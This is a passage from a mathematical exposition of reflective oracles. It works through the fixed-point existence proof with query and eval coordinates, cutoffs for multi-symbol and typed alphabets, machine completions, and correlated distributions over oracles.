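The condition on eval′(M) depends only on what M does in its first step:

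| First step of M | Condition on eval′(M) |
|---|---|
| Deterministic step to N | eval′(M) = eval(N) |
| Coin flip, leading to N with probability r and to N′ otherwise | eval′(M) = r · eval(N) + (1 − r) · eval(N′) |
| Halts with output 1 | eval′(M) = 1 |
| Halts with output 0 | eval′(M) = 0 |
| Halts with any other output | none |
| Queries the oracle on (K, p), leading to N on answer 0 and to N′ on answer 1 | eval′(M) = (1 − q) · eval(N) + q · eval(N′), where q = query(K, p) |

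These conditions treat halting as a separate step. Wyeth and colleagues point out that some machines can halt in the same step that they read a random bit. For those machines, the output's value has to replace eval(N) or eval(N′).

The liar machine L shows how the map works. Write x for query(L, 1/2) and e for eval(L), and suppose that eval already has the correct values, 1 and 0, at the two states in which L halts. The map then sends (x, e) to (x′, e′), where e′ = 1 − x, and x′ is 1 if e > 1/2, 0 if e < 1/2, and arbitrary if e = 1/2. The only fixed point is x = e = 1/2. Applying the map repeatedly may not lead there. Starting from (x, e) = (1, 1), it gives (1, 0), (0, 0), (0, 1) and then (1, 1) again.

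Both sets of conditions refer to the old values, so query′ has to match eval rather than eval′. This keeps the sets convex. For example, if a machine M halts with output 2, eval′(M) can be any number. If query′(M, p) had to match eval′(M), then the pair (query′(M, p), eval′(M)) could be (0, 0) or (1, 1), but it could not be any point on the line segment between them, except possibly the one where eval′(M) = p.

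### Why eval is a separate coordinate

Let U be a machine that repeatedly asks the oracle the same question, which can be about any other machine, until the answer is 1, and then outputs 1. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, the first n answers are all 0 with probability (1 − x)ⁿ. For x > 0 this tends to zero as n grows, so P(U = 1) is 1 however small x is. At x = 0, U never halts, so P(U = 1) is 0.

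A map that set eval′(U) equal to P(U = 1) would not have a closed graph. The value would stay at 1 as x shrinks to zero, but at x = 0 the map would allow only 0.

The one-step condition avoids this. After an answer of 0, U is back in its original state, and after an answer of 1 it goes on to output 1, so the condition at a fixed point is

eval(U) = x + (1 − x) · eval(U).

Both sides are continuous in x and eval(U). The equation simplifies to x · (1 − eval(U)) = 0. If x is positive, eval(U) must be 1, which is the true probability. If x is zero, the equation holds for any eval(U) in [0, 1]. With x on the horizontal axis and eval(U) on the vertical axis, the solutions form the top and left sides of the unit square. This set contains all its limit points, including the corner (0, 1), which is missing from the graph of the true probability.

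The same freedom is well known in the theory of Markov chains, random processes whose next state depends only on the current one. Once the oracle is fixed, a run of a machine is a Markov chain, because each call uses fresh randomness. The probability of ever reaching a given set of states satisfies one-step equations like those for eval, but other functions may satisfy them too. *Classification of chains and states* gives the standard theorem that the true probabilities are the smallest non-negative solution. *Chapter 3. Hitting times and Hitting Probabilities* has an example with four states from which the target cannot be reached, so the true probability there is 0, but any constant solves the equations on those four states.

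For machines, then, P(M = 1) is the smallest solution. Swapping the two outputs shows that 1 − P(M = 0) is the largest solution with values in [0, 1]. We could make eval exact by requiring it to be the smallest solution, but then the graph would no longer be closed, as U shows.

### Checking the hypotheses

The Kakutani–Fan–Glicksberg theorem has hypotheses about the set A, the values of f and the graph of f.

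The set A lies in a countable product of real lines, which is locally convex and Hausdorff. A is a product of intervals, so it is nonempty and convex, and it is compact by the diagonal argument for the Hilbert cube. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the whole proof as nonconstructive and dependent on the axiom of choice.

The conditions on (query′, eval′) apply to each coordinate separately, either fixing it to a single number or allowing any value in [0, 1]. Each fixed number is 0, 1, an old value or a weighted average of two old values, so it also lies in [0, 1]. The set f(query, eval) is therefore a product of single points and intervals, which makes it nonempty, convex and closed. Fan's version of the theorem explicitly requires the values of f to be closed, while in the closed-graph version this follows from the other hypotheses.

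To prove that f has a closed graph, suppose that (queryₙ, evalₙ) converges to (query, eval), that (query′ₙ, eval′ₙ) converges to (query′, eval′), and that (query′ₙ, eval′ₙ) lies in f(queryₙ, evalₙ) for every n. We need to show that (query′, eval′) lies in f(query, eval).

The conditions on eval′ are equations between continuous functions of finitely many coordinates, so we can take limits on both sides. In the case of an oracle call, for example, we have

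eval′ₙ(M) = (1 − qₙ) · evalₙ(N) + qₙ · evalₙ(N′)

for every n. Each of the sequences in this equation converges, and the equation therefore also holds for the limits.

The argument from the finite case also applies to query′, with the coordinate eval(M) in place of the polynomial for P(M = 1). If eval(M) > p, then there is some n₀ such that evalₙ(M) > p for all n ≥ n₀. For those n, query′ₙ(M, p) = 1, so the limit query′(M, p) is also 1. The number n₀ may differ between queries, because convergence in the product topology only requires each coordinate to converge separately.

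The theorem now gives a point (query, eval) that lies in f(query, eval). The proof uses convexity only for the individual sets f(query, eval). The condition for an oracle call multiplies one coordinate by another, so the graph of f is not convex, and the set of fixed points need not be convex either.

### Sequences and countable index sets

Appendix B uses sequences in its closed-graph argument without explaining why they are enough. In a general topological space, a set can contain the limit of every convergent sequence of its points without being closed, so checking sequences may not prove that the graph is closed. Glicksberg avoids this problem by using nets.

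Cole Wyeth raised the point in a comment on Benya_Fallenstein's *Multibit reflective oracles* (2015), a forum post with a closely related proof. Wyeth explained that the space is metrizable, meaning that its notion of convergence comes from a metric, such as the one given earlier for the Hilbert cube. By a theorem in Rudin's textbook *Functional Analysis*, a topological vector space is metrizable if it has a countable local base, which is a countable family of neighbourhoods of zero such that every neighbourhood of zero contains one of them. Wyeth and colleagues later wrote the argument out for their own version of the proof. With the coordinates listed in some order, the n-th neighbourhood in the family consists of the points whose first n coordinates are all within 1/n of zero. Any neighbourhood of zero restricts only finitely many coordinates, each by some positive amount, so it contains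 the n-th member of the family for large enough n.

The argument requires the coordinates to be countable. With uncountably many, a set can have limit points that no sequence in the set converges to. For example, let C be the set of tables with at most countably many nonzero entries. If a sequence of tables in C converges, its limit can be nonzero only in entries where some table in the sequence is nonzero. There are only countably many such entries, so the limit is in C. But C is not closed. The table with 1 in every entry is not in C, yet every neighbourhood of it restricts only finitely many entries and so contains a table in C, with 1 in those entries and 0 everywhere else.

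If queries could have any real number as their threshold, instead of only rational ones, there would be uncountably many of them. The existence proof would still work, because Tychonoff's theorem gives compactness and the closed-graph argument carries over to nets almost unchanged. In *Lecture 1. The Kakutani–Glicksberg–Ky Fan fixed point theorem*, Delatte (2022) proves the closed-graph form for every locally convex Hausdorff space, so, contrary to Wyeth's comment, using the closed-graph property instead of upper semicontinuity does not require metrizability. The index set has to be countable only if the proof uses sequences. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* states Fan's theorem only for countable products of [0, 1], where sequences are enough.

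### From a fixed point to an oracle

Let (query, eval) be a fixed point, and let O′ be the oracle that answers 1 to the query (M, p) with probability query(M, p). We still have to show that eval has something to do with how machines behave when they run with O′. The claim is that, for every machine M,

P(M = 1) ≤ eval(M) ≤ P(M ≠ 0).

Here M ≠ 0 means that M does not output 0, either because it outputs something else or because it never halts.

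The proof is by induction on running time. Let aₙ(M) be the probability that M halts with output 1 within n steps, and bₙ(M) the probability that it halts with output 0 within n steps. We show that aₙ(M) ≤ eval(M) ≤ 1 − bₙ(M) for every n and every machine M.

For n = 0, no machine has halted yet, so the inequalities require only that eval(M) lie between 0 and 1. Suppose they hold for n and for all machines. The induction step has four cases, depending on the first step of M.

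- If M moves to N by a deterministic step, then aₙ₊₁(M) = aₙ(N), bₙ₊₁(M) = bₙ(N) and eval(M) = eval(N), so the inequalities for N carry over to M.
- If M flips a coin, all three quantities for M are averages of those for N and N′ with the same weights, so the inequalities carry over again.
- If M queries the oracle and q is the probability that the answer is 1, then aₙ₊₁(M) = (1 − q) · aₙ(N) + q · aₙ(N′). This is at most (1 − q) · eval(N) + q · eval(N′), which is eval(M). The upper bound works in the same way.
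- If M halts with output 1, then aₙ₊₁(M) = 1, bₙ₊₁(M) = 0 and eval(M) = 1. If it halts with output 0, then aₙ₊₁(M) = 0, bₙ₊₁(M) = 1 and eval(M) = 0. If it halts with any other output, both probabilities are 0, and any value of eval(M) satisfies the inequalities.

For oracle calls, the proof relies on the rule that each call uses fresh randomness. If the oracle reused its earlier answers, the rest of the run would depend on those answers as well as on the state N or N′. The induction also has to cover all machines at once, because one step turns M into a different machine.

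As n grows, aₙ(M) tends to P(M = 1) and bₙ(M) tends to P(M = 0), which proves the claim. Fallenstein and colleagues state the upper bound as the probability that M returns something other than 0 within the time limit. Taken literally, this fails for a machine that takes longer than the limit to output 1, because this upper bound is then 0 while eval(M) is 1. The correct bound for the induction is the probability that M has not returned 0 within the time limit.

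It remains to check that O′ is reflective. If P(M = 1) > p, then eval(M) > p, so the first condition on query gives O′(M, p) = 1. If P(M = 0) > 1 − p, then eval(M) ≤ 1 − P(M = 0) < p, so the second condition gives O′(M, p) = 0.

The proof also shows that O′ is a step reflective oracle with cutoff eval(M), because its answers about M switch from 1 to 0 at that single number. Kusum requires the cutoff to lie between the same two bounds, and notes that it determines how the probability of never halting is shared between the two outputs. A program can find the cutoff to any accuracy by repeated halving. It asks about the midpoint of the current interval and keeps the upper half if the answer is 1 and the lower half if the answer is 0. Ten questions narrow the cutoff to an interval of length 1/1024. If a midpoint equals the cutoff, the answer may be random, but the program can keep either half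 because the cutoff is an endpoint of both.

The earlier machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise loops. If its loop is a single state Z that leads back to itself, the condition for Z is eval(Z) = eval(Z), which allows any value in [0, 1]. The machine's cutoff is 0.3 + 0.2 · eval(Z), so it can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5. If eval(Z) = 1/2, half of the 0.2 probability of looping counts towards each output and the cutoff is 0.4. The same value of eval(Z) applies to every machine that can end up in Z. If a machine runs for ever without repeating a state, flipping a coin or calling the oracle, all the states it passes through must have the same value, which can again be any number in [0, 1].

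The machine W repeats the query (W, 1/2) until the answer is 0, so it combines a loop with self-reference. As before, the oracle must always answer 1 to that query, so W never halts and its one-step condition allows any value of eval(W). But an answer of 1 at threshold 1/2 requires eval(W) ≥ 1/2, so the cutoff lies between 1/2 and 1, and the oracle must answer 1 to (W, 0.3). Leike and colleagues' definition does not constrain that answer.

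### Leaving eval out, or making it exact

If an oracle only has to meet the two conditions and does not need a single cutoff for each machine, a shorter argument without eval proves that it exists. Each table of answers maps to a box of new tables. The side of the box for the query (M, p) is {1} if P(M = 1) > p, {0} if P(M = 0) > 1 − p, and [0, 1] otherwise. Since P(M = 1) + P(M = 0) ≤ 1, the first two cases cannot both occur, so every box is nonempty and convex.

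The graph of this map is closed even though output probabilities can jump. Suppose P(M = 1) > p for the limit of a sequence of tables. Then, for some n, M outputs 1 within n steps with probability above p. In n steps M can reach only finitely many queries, so this probability is a polynomial in finitely many entries and stays above p for all tables far enough along the sequence. The same argument works for output 0. In the limit, the probability of an output can drop, as it does for U, but it cannot rise, and only a rise would violate the conditions. The fixed points of this map are exactly the reflective oracles in the sense of Leike and colleagues.

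This shorter argument does not guarantee a cutoff, because it lets the oracle answer each threshold independently inside the gap for a non-halting machine. Requiring a cutoff in the boxes would make them non-convex. For example, the average of a table that switches from 1 to 0 at 0.3 and one that switches at 0.5 equals 1/2 at all thresholds in between, so it has no single cutoff. With eval as a separate coordinate, each value of the map leaves the answers about M free at no more than one threshold, and the eval coordinates determine the cutoff.

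*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also uses pairs (query, eval), but makes eval exact. Its oracle answers questions about a predictor, which is a weighted mixture of many machines, and eval is the probability that the predictor assigns to each possible next symbol after each history. eval′ must equal the predictor's true probability under the current oracle. For the graph to be closed, this probability has to be a continuous function of the oracle's answers, so the proof allows only machines that, at each stage of the output, fix a maximum number of oracle calls for that stage before making the first one.

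The paper uses an example to show why some such limit is necessary. A machine keeps asking the oracle new questions until it gets the answer 1, then writes its output and stops. Fix a number c > 0. For n at least c, the n-th table gives the answer 1 probability c/n for each of the first n questions and 0 for the rest. As n grows, the tables converge to the table of zeros, with which the machine never stops. But with the n-th table it stops with probability 1 − (1 − c/n)ⁿ, which tends to 1 − e⁻ᶜ. This limit is about 0.63 for c = 1 and differs for other values of c, although the tables converge to the table of zeros in every case.

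The one-step conditions of Appendix B handle this machine without a bound on the number of calls. Let Uᵢ be its state just before question i, and let xᵢ be the probability that the answer is 1. The conditions are then eval(Uᵢ) = xᵢ + (1 − xᵢ) · eval(Uᵢ₊₁). When every xᵢ is 0, they require only that all the states have the same value. That value can be 0.63 or any other number in [0, 1], so every limit of this kind is still a solution.

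When machines do limit their calls in advance, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves continuity by cutting off the tree of possible runs at a finite depth. The probabilities of reaching the points where a machine is about to make its first call do not depend on the oracle, and finitely many of these points account for all but a small part of the total probability. From each of them, the machine can make at most some fixed number N of further calls. Any path from there is therefore at most 2ᴺ times as likely under a given oracle as under one that answers every question by flipping a fair coin. So if the paths beyond a certain depth have a small enough total probability under the fair coin, they have a small total probability under every oracle. Cutting them off leaves a finite tree, whose probabilities are polynomials in finitely many of the oracle's answers. For longer outputs,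 the proof repeats this argument stage by stage.

The limit on calls may be random. For example, a machine may flip a coin until it gets a 1, on the i-th flip, and then make at most 4ⁱ calls. The expected limit is infinite, but the machine's output probability is still continuous. Restricting the machines lets the proof give an oracle whose answers concern the predictor's actual probabilities. Appendix B allows any machine, but its eval(M) may include some of the probability that M never halts.

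### Fixing some answers in advance

Fallenstein and colleagues prove a more general statement, Theorem 2.1(ii). For any oracle O and any set R of queries, there is an oracle O′ that is reflective on R (it satisfies the conditions for every query in R) and has the same answer probabilities as O for every query outside R. Part (i), the existence of a reflective oracle, is the case in which R contains all queries.

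The only change to the proof is that, for a query (M, p) outside R, the condition on query′ becomes query′(M, p) = O(M, p). This prescribes a constant, so the values of the map are still nonempty, closed and convex, and the new condition is preserved under limits. The conditions on eval′ do not mention R. They still describe how machines behave when they run with all of O′, including the fixed answers, and the induction still works unchanged.

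The fixed answers do not have to be correct. Let R contain every query except (L, 1/2), where L is the liar, and fix the answer to that query at 0. Then L always outputs 1, so eval(L) = 1. O′ correctly answers 1 to (L, p) for every other p below 1, but the fixed answer at 1/2 is wrong. To get an oracle that is reflective on all queries, we have to choose fixed answers that are still correct once the theorem supplies the other answers.

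Wyeth and colleagues describe a general way of choosing them. Take a set of machines that ask only about machines in the same set, and an oracle O that is reflective on all queries about them. Let R contain all the other queries. The new oracle O′ agrees with O on every question these machines can ask, so they behave as before and the answers about them remain correct. O′ is therefore reflective on all queries. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to extending a linearly independent set of vectors to a basis. The truth-teller, which asks only about itself, is such a set with one member. The earlier argument that every Nash equilibrium of a two-action game with rational payoffs comes from some reflective oracle has the same form, but uses a closed set of queries instead of a set of machines.

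The oracle can give any answer about a machine that never halts and never calls the oracle, since no answer about such a machine can be wrong. Let ν be any probability distribution over infinite sequences of bits. For each finite string s, there is a machine that starts with s on its tape and runs forever, and its cutoff can be set to the probability under ν that the next bit after s is 1. By the theorem, some reflective oracle has all these cutoffs. A program with that oracle can then sample from ν one bit at a time by comparing a random number with the relevant cutoff, even if ν is not computable. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that every such distribution is computable with a suitable reflective oracle. No single oracle works for all of them, because there are uncountably many distributions and only countably many programs.

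Fixed answers can also destroy the cutoff property. Suppose we fix the answer to (Z, 0.3) at 0 and to (Z, 0.6) at 1, where Z is the state that loops forever, and let R contain all the other queries. The resulting oracle meets the two conditions for every machine, since they don't constrain answers about Z. But its answers about Z do not switch from 1 to 0 at a single number, so it is not a step reflective oracle. To obtain one, we have to fix the answers about a machine at all thresholds together, with a single cutoff within the bounds for that machine.

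## Machines with more than two outputs

A machine with two possible outputs needs only one cutoff. If the oracle's answers about output 1 switch at q, we can treat q as the probability of output 1 and 1 − q as the probability of output 0. With three or more outputs, the oracle needs separate answers about each output, and the two-output conditions don't ensure that the resulting probabilities add up to 1.

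Let M be a machine that outputs a with probability 0.2, b with probability 0.3 and c with probability 0.1, and otherwise runs forever. If we apply the earlier conditions to each symbol in turn, treating that symbol as output 1 and the others as output 0, the cutoff can lie anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 for a, from 0.3 to 0.7 for b, and from 0.1 to 0.5 for c. Each of these cutoffs is acceptable by itself, but the three lowest add up to 0.6 and the three highest to 1.8, so neither set is a probability distribution. A program that uses the oracle to predict an opponent with three moves could make little use of such cutoffs.

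The cutoffs can fail to sum to 1 only when a machine may run forever or output something outside the alphabet. If a machine is certain to output a, b or c, each cutoff equals the true probability of its symbol, so the cutoffs sum to 1.

### Strings of bits

In January 2015 Benya_Fallenstein described a multibit oracle for machines that write bits one at a time and cannot erase them. A query (M, x, p) concerns the probability that M's output starts with the finite string x. (In that post the oracle answers 1 when the threshold is above the probability, the reverse of the convention here.) The value eval(M) is now a function on finite strings, with eval(M)(x) = 1 for the empty string and

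eval(M)(x) = eval(M)(x0) + eval(M)(x1)

for every x. Such a function describes a probability distribution over infinite bit sequences. If M stops writing after some prefix, eval(M) supplies an arbitrary distribution for the missing bits.

The one-step rules for deterministic steps, coin flips and oracle calls stay the same, and a new rule covers writing. If M writes 1 and moves to N, then eval′(M)(1y) = eval(N)(y) and eval′(M)(0y) = 0 for every string y. By induction on the number of steps, eval(M)(x) is at least the probability that M's output starts with x. The upper bound follows without a second induction, because the values for all strings of the same length add up to 1. So eval(M)(x) is at most 1 minus the probability that the output starts with another string of that length.

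Compactness can fail when there are infinitely many possible outputs. For example, if the n-th distribution over the whole numbers puts all its probability on n, every entry tends to 0, so the limit is a table of zeros, which is not a distribution. The multibit version avoids this because each of its equations involves at most three entries and so still holds in the limit. If the probability moves along the strings 1, 11, 111 and so on, the limit puts it all on the infinite sequence of 1s, which is one of the possible outputs.

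Multibit queries turned out to be convenient but unnecessary. Benya_Fallenstein mentions a construction that uses three separate tricks to build a multibit oracle from a single-bit one. A follow-up post, *single bit reflective oracles are enough*, gives a simpler approach for sequence prediction, in which each machine reads all the bits so far and outputs only the next one. A single-bit oracle then gives the conditional probability of each bit, and multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of any finite string.

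That works for machines written in this form from the start, but translating M into this form can go wrong. Suppose we encode a as 0, b as 10 and c as 11. One program runs M and outputs the first bit of the code. Another reruns M until it gets b or c, then outputs the second bit. The first program outputs 1 with probability 0.4 and runs forever with probability 0.4, so the oracle may put the probability that the first bit is 1 as low as 0.4. The second program has a 0.2 chance of rerunning M after each run, so it outputs the bit for b with probability 0.3/(1 − 0.2) = 0.375, and the oracle may assign that bit the same probability. Multiplying the two gives b a probability of 0.15, but M outputs b with probability 0.3.

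### One cutoff for each symbol

Wyeth and colleagues handle any finite alphabet directly. A query (M, α, p) now includes a symbol α and asks whether M outputs α with probability above p. An oracle O is a step reflective oracle if, for every machine M, there are cutoffs q_α, one for each symbol, such that

- the cutoffs add up to 1;
- P(M = α) ≤ q_α ≤ 1 − Σ P(M = β), where the sum runs over the symbols β other than α;
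- O(M, α, p) = 1 for p < q_α, and O(M, α, p) = 0 for p > q_α.

The oracle's answer may be random when p = q_α. The cutoffs are unique, because if two candidates differed, the oracle would have to answer both 0 and 1 at some rational threshold between them. The upper bound in the second condition is redundant, since it follows from the lower bounds for the other symbols and the requirement that the cutoffs add up to 1.

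For the machine M above, the cutoffs must have the form

(0.2, 0.3, 0.1) + 0.4 · (z_a, z_b, z_c),

where the z's are non-negative and add up to 1. They describe how the oracle divides the 0.4 probability of running for ever. If half of it goes to a and a quarter each to b and c, the cutoffs are (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). At threshold 0.35 the oracle then answers 1 about a and b and 0 about c.

The binary definition of Leike and colleagues doesn't require a cutoff, so the oracle may randomise at every threshold in the gap. They still obtain a distribution through a search that repeatedly halves the interval. The limit of the search is random, and its expected value serves as the probability of output 1. If a machine never halts and the oracle flips a fair coin at every threshold, each answer keeps the upper or lower half of the interval with equal probability. The limit is then uniform on [0, 1] and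 its expected value is 1/2, which leaves 1/2 for output 0. With three symbols, however, three separate searches give three expected values of 1/2, which add up to 3/2 rather than 1. Wyeth and colleagues therefore keep the stricter definition, although the looser one slightly simplifies the proof that some reflective oracle is limit computable.

The appendix to Wyeth and colleagues' paper states the upper bound as 1 − P(M ≠ α), which is ambiguous. Suppose the alphabet is a, b and c, and a machine outputs a half the time and a string outside the alphabet the other half. If that string counts towards M ≠ α, the upper bounds for a, b and c are 0.5, 0 and 0, so no cutoffs could add up to 1. Fallenstein and colleagues also count runs that never halt when they write P(M ≠ 0), but doing so here would force every cutoff to equal P(M = α), and the cutoffs would add up to less than 1 whenever M might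 never halt. M ≠ α therefore has to mean that M outputs a different symbol of the alphabet. This reading agrees with the sum in the paper's main-text definition, and a footnote there also treats an output of the wrong type as a failure to halt.

### The proof on a simplex

The existence proof extends the query/eval construction by making eval(M) a distribution instead of a number. The set of distributions over a finite alphabet is a simplex. For three symbols, it is a triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each query coordinate can still be any number in [0, 1], and the coordinates need not add up to 1 over the symbols. For example, with cutoffs (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the oracle answers 1 about all three symbols at threshold 0.15.

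The conditions on query′ compare the threshold p with the entry of eval(M) for the symbol in question. If M halts with a symbol of the alphabet, eval′(M) is the corresponding corner of the simplex. If M halts with anything else, eval′(M) can be any point of the simplex. The other rules are unchanged, except that they average distributions instead of numbers.

In the two-output proof it was obvious that the map's values are nonempty, because we could choose each coordinate separately. Now the entries of eval′(M) have to add up to 1, and the rules might have prescribed entries that don't. They never do, because each rule uses the same weights for every symbol. Suppose M calls the oracle, which answers 1 with probability 0.25, and that eval(N) = (0.6, 0.4, 0) after the answer 0 and eval(N′) = (0.2, 0, 0.8) after the answer 1. Then

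eval′(M) = 0.75 · (0.6, 0.4, 0) + 0.25 · (0.2, 0, 0.8) = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2),

which is again a distribution. In general, an average of two points of a convex set lies in that set.

Both the old table and the new one have to be restricted to the simplex. If eval(N) could be (1, 1, 1), a deterministic step from M to N would require eval′(M) to be (1, 1, 1) too. That point is outside the simplex, so the map would have an empty value at that table and the fixed-point theorem would not apply. If neither table were restricted, fixed points would exist, but a state that loops forever could have the value (0, 0, 0) or (1, 1, 1). The cutoffs of M could then add up to 0.6 or 1.8 again.

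The remaining hypotheses take little new work to check. Each value of the map is a product of single points, intervals and simplices, so it is closed and convex. The space is compact because it is a product of compact sets, and the closed-graph argument applies to one symbol at a time. The alphabet must be finite, or the total probability could drop in the limit, as it did for distributions over the whole numbers.

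### A worked example with three symbols

How the looping probability was divided did not affect M's behavior in the earlier example, but it can change the actual output probabilities of a machine that queries the oracle about itself.

Let E be a machine with output alphabet {a, b, c} that starts with the query (E, a, 1/3). If the answer is 1, it outputs b. If the answer is 0, it makes the query (E, b, 1/3), then outputs a if the second answer is 0 and loops forever if it is 1. Write x and y for the probabilities that the oracle answers 1 to the first and second queries. Then E outputs b with probability x, outputs a with probability (1 − x)(1 − y), never outputs c, and loops with probability (1 − x)y.

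Suppose eval(Z) = (0, 0, 1), so all the looping probability goes to c. The cutoffs for a and b are then q_a = (1 − x)(1 − y) and q_b = x.

- If q_a > 1/3, then x = 1, which makes q_a = 0, a contradiction.
- If q_a < 1/3, then x = 0, so q_b = 0 and y = 0. This makes q_a = 1, again a contradiction.

So q_a = 1/3. If x were above 1/3, y would be 1 and q_a would be 0. If x were below 1/3, y would be 0 and q_a would be above 2/3. Both contradict q_a = 1/3, so x = 1/3. Then (2/3)(1 − y) = 1/3, which gives y = 1/2. All three cutoffs are 1/3.

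The same kind of argument gives exactly one solution when all the looping probability goes to a, and one when it all goes to b:

| Symbol that receives Z's probability | x | y | E outputs a | E outputs b | E loops | Cutoffs for a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2/3 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| c | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

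In the second row, E never halts, yet the oracle answers as if E always outputs b. The definition allows this because E produces no output that could contradict those answers.

### Prescribing part of the solution

We can show that each row of the table occurs by restricting the space to points where eval(Z) has the chosen value. The map preserves this restriction because its rule for Z is eval′(Z) = eval(Z), so the fixed-point theorem still applies.

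Benya_Fallenstein proves a general theorem of this kind for the multibit version. Here, a partial oracle prescribes some of the query values, some of the eval values, or both. The theorem requires that, from any table with the prescribed entries, the one-step rules allow a new table that also has those entries. Prescribing eval(Z) meets this requirement. Prescribing a probability of 0.3 that a machine's output starts with 1 violates it if the machine writes 1 in its first step, because the rules then require a probability of 1. The theorem is more restrictive than that of Fallenstein and colleagues, which lets us fix even wrong answers, but the resulting oracle is reflective everywhere.

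The earlier method of Wyeth and colleagues, which fixes correct answers about a self-contained set of machines, also works with several symbols. However, we have to choose all of a machine's cutoffs together so that they add up to 1.

But prescribing the answers about Z does not determine eval(Z). The oracle's cutoffs for Z could be (1, 0, 0) while the fixed point has eval(Z) = (0, 0, 1), so the looping probability of E goes to c. The oracle still satisfies the definition, which does not require the cutoffs of E to match those of Z. To make them match, we must also fix eval(Z).

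### Completing a machine that may not halt

Suppose M reads the symbols so far and outputs the next one with the probabilities given at the start. It halts with probability 0.6 each time, so the chance that it produces ten symbols is 0.6¹⁰, about 0.006. If we instead use the cutoffs as the probabilities of the next symbol, they sum to 1, and multiplying them along each string gives a full distribution over infinite sequences. Wyeth and colleagues call this the completion of the machine.

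A program with the oracle can sample from the completion without running M. With cutoffs (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), it divides the unit interval into [0, 0.4] for a, [0.4, 0.8] for b and [0.8, 1] for c. It then draws a random number bit by bit and narrows down the cutoffs by repeated halving until it can tell which interval contains the number. The number 0.63, for instance, gives b. The program halts with probability 1, because a random number lands exactly on a boundary with probability 0. So for every machine that may run for ever, another machine almost surely halts and has the same cutoffs.

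The completion depends on the machine as well as its output probabilities. Two programs that both loop forever can have different cutoffs, and so can a program and another that simulates it step by step. Leike and colleagues describe a machine that runs another machine as having the same completion as the machine it runs, but their conditions don't guarantee this for a direct simulation. A program that needs the completion of M should sample from the cutoffs, as above.

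*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* and Kusum both use the binary step definition and build their predictors from the completions of all machines. The oracle arbitrarily divides the probability that a machine loops, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* considers it a drawback that this division affects the predictions in ways unrelated to the machines' simplicity.

### Typed alphabets

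In many applications, different machines have different sets of outputs. For example, an agent outputs actions, while its environment outputs percepts (observations and rewards). The machines must share a single reflective oracle instead of having one for each set of outputs, because the agent has to query the oracle about the environment, and the environment may contain programs that query it about the agent.

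Wyeth and colleagues therefore split one alphabet into disjoint types and require the cutoffs to add up to 1 within each type. In the proof, eval(M) becomes a list of distributions, one for each type, so it lies in a product of simplices, which is still compact and convex. The symbol in a query identifies the distribution being queried, and outputs of any other type count as a failure to halt.

Suppose the actions are left and right, the percepts are win and lose, and a machine outputs left with probability 0.5 and win with probability 0.3, and loops with probability 0.2. When the machine is used as a source of actions, its cutoff for left is between 0.5 and 1, and right gets the remainder. When it is used as a source of percepts, its cutoff for win is between 0.3 and 1, and lose gets the remainder.

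The rule for halting needs a small change that the paper doesn't state. If a machine halts with left, the untyped rule sets the entry for left to 1 and every other entry to 0, including those for win and lose. But the entries for win and lose must add up to 1, so the map would have an empty value. The rule should apply only to symbols of the same type as the output and leave the distributions for the other types free.

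## Distributions over oracles and maps that depend on parameters

The existence theorem guarantees at least one reflective oracle, but there are often many, and some lead to better results than others for the programs that use them. *Cooperative Oracles Introduction* gives each machine a utility function and chooses among the oracles by Pareto optimality, which means that no machine can gain without another losing. A related problem is how the oracle's answers change with an adjustable parameter θ of the machines, such as an agent's policy. Both problems require a further argument about the set of reflective oracles. If that argument uses Kakutani's theorem, the set has to be convex, and the truth-teller shows that it may not be.

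Even a single query can have more than one consistent answer probability. Let V be a machine that outputs the oracle's answer to (V, 1/2) with probability 1/3, and otherwise outputs 1 with probability θ. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, then P(V = 1) = (x + 2θ)/3. The value x = 0 is consistent when θ ≤ 3/4, and x = 1 is consistent when θ ≥ 1/4. When θ is between 1/4 and 3/4, x = 3/2 − 2θ is also consistent, because it makes P(V = 1) exactly 1/2.

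As θ rises from 0 to 1, x must go from 0 to 1, but the intermediate solutions for x decrease as θ rises, so any rule that picks one x for each θ must jump somewhere. Suppose the rule picks 0 whenever it can, and someone who knows x sets θ to 0.9 − 0.8x. If θ ≤ 3/4, then x = 0 and θ would have to be 0.9. If θ > 3/4, then x = 1 and θ would have to be 0.1. No θ is therefore consistent with the rule. Treating θ as an extra coordinate in the original existence proof would give the compatible pair θ = x = 1/2, but at θ = 1/2 the rule picks the oracle with x = 0.

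### Drawing all the answers at once

In *A correlated analogue of reflective oracles*, Jessica Taylor replaces the single oracle with a probability distribution μ over tables of definite answers. One draw from μ determines every answer, and all machines use the same table. Ordinary reflective oracles, such as those of Kusum, randomise separately at each call.

Taylor considers a finite list of machines that provably halt. Each machine M outputs a query with a finite list of possible answers. A table O lists an answer O(M) for each machine, and the query gives each possible answer a score, written sₐ(O) for answer a, that depends on O. Under a distribution over tables, the correct answers to a query are the ones with the highest expected score. A distribution μ is reflective if, for every machine M and every answer a that has positive probability, a is correct after we condition μ on O(M)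 = a.

The scores in M's query may not depend on O(M) itself. Otherwise the liar paradox would return, because conditioning on O(M) = a leaves no randomness in the answer. Machines can still refer to each other in a circle.

The conditioning is necessary for convexity. The *MIRIx Stanford report* describes a May 2015 workshop, which included Taylor, that tried distributions over deterministic oracles without it. This gave what the report calls a joint Nash equilibrium, in which each player's actions must be best responses to the overall distribution of the other players' actions. The set of these equilibria is not convex. Suppose two drivers want to choose the same side of the road, and they both choose 0 with probability 3/4 and otherwise both choose 1. This is a weighted average of two equilibria, but it fails the 2015 condition because action 1 is a bad reply to someone who chooses 0 three-quarters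 of the time. It satisfies Taylor's condition because a driver who receives the answer 1 knows that the other driver has received it too.

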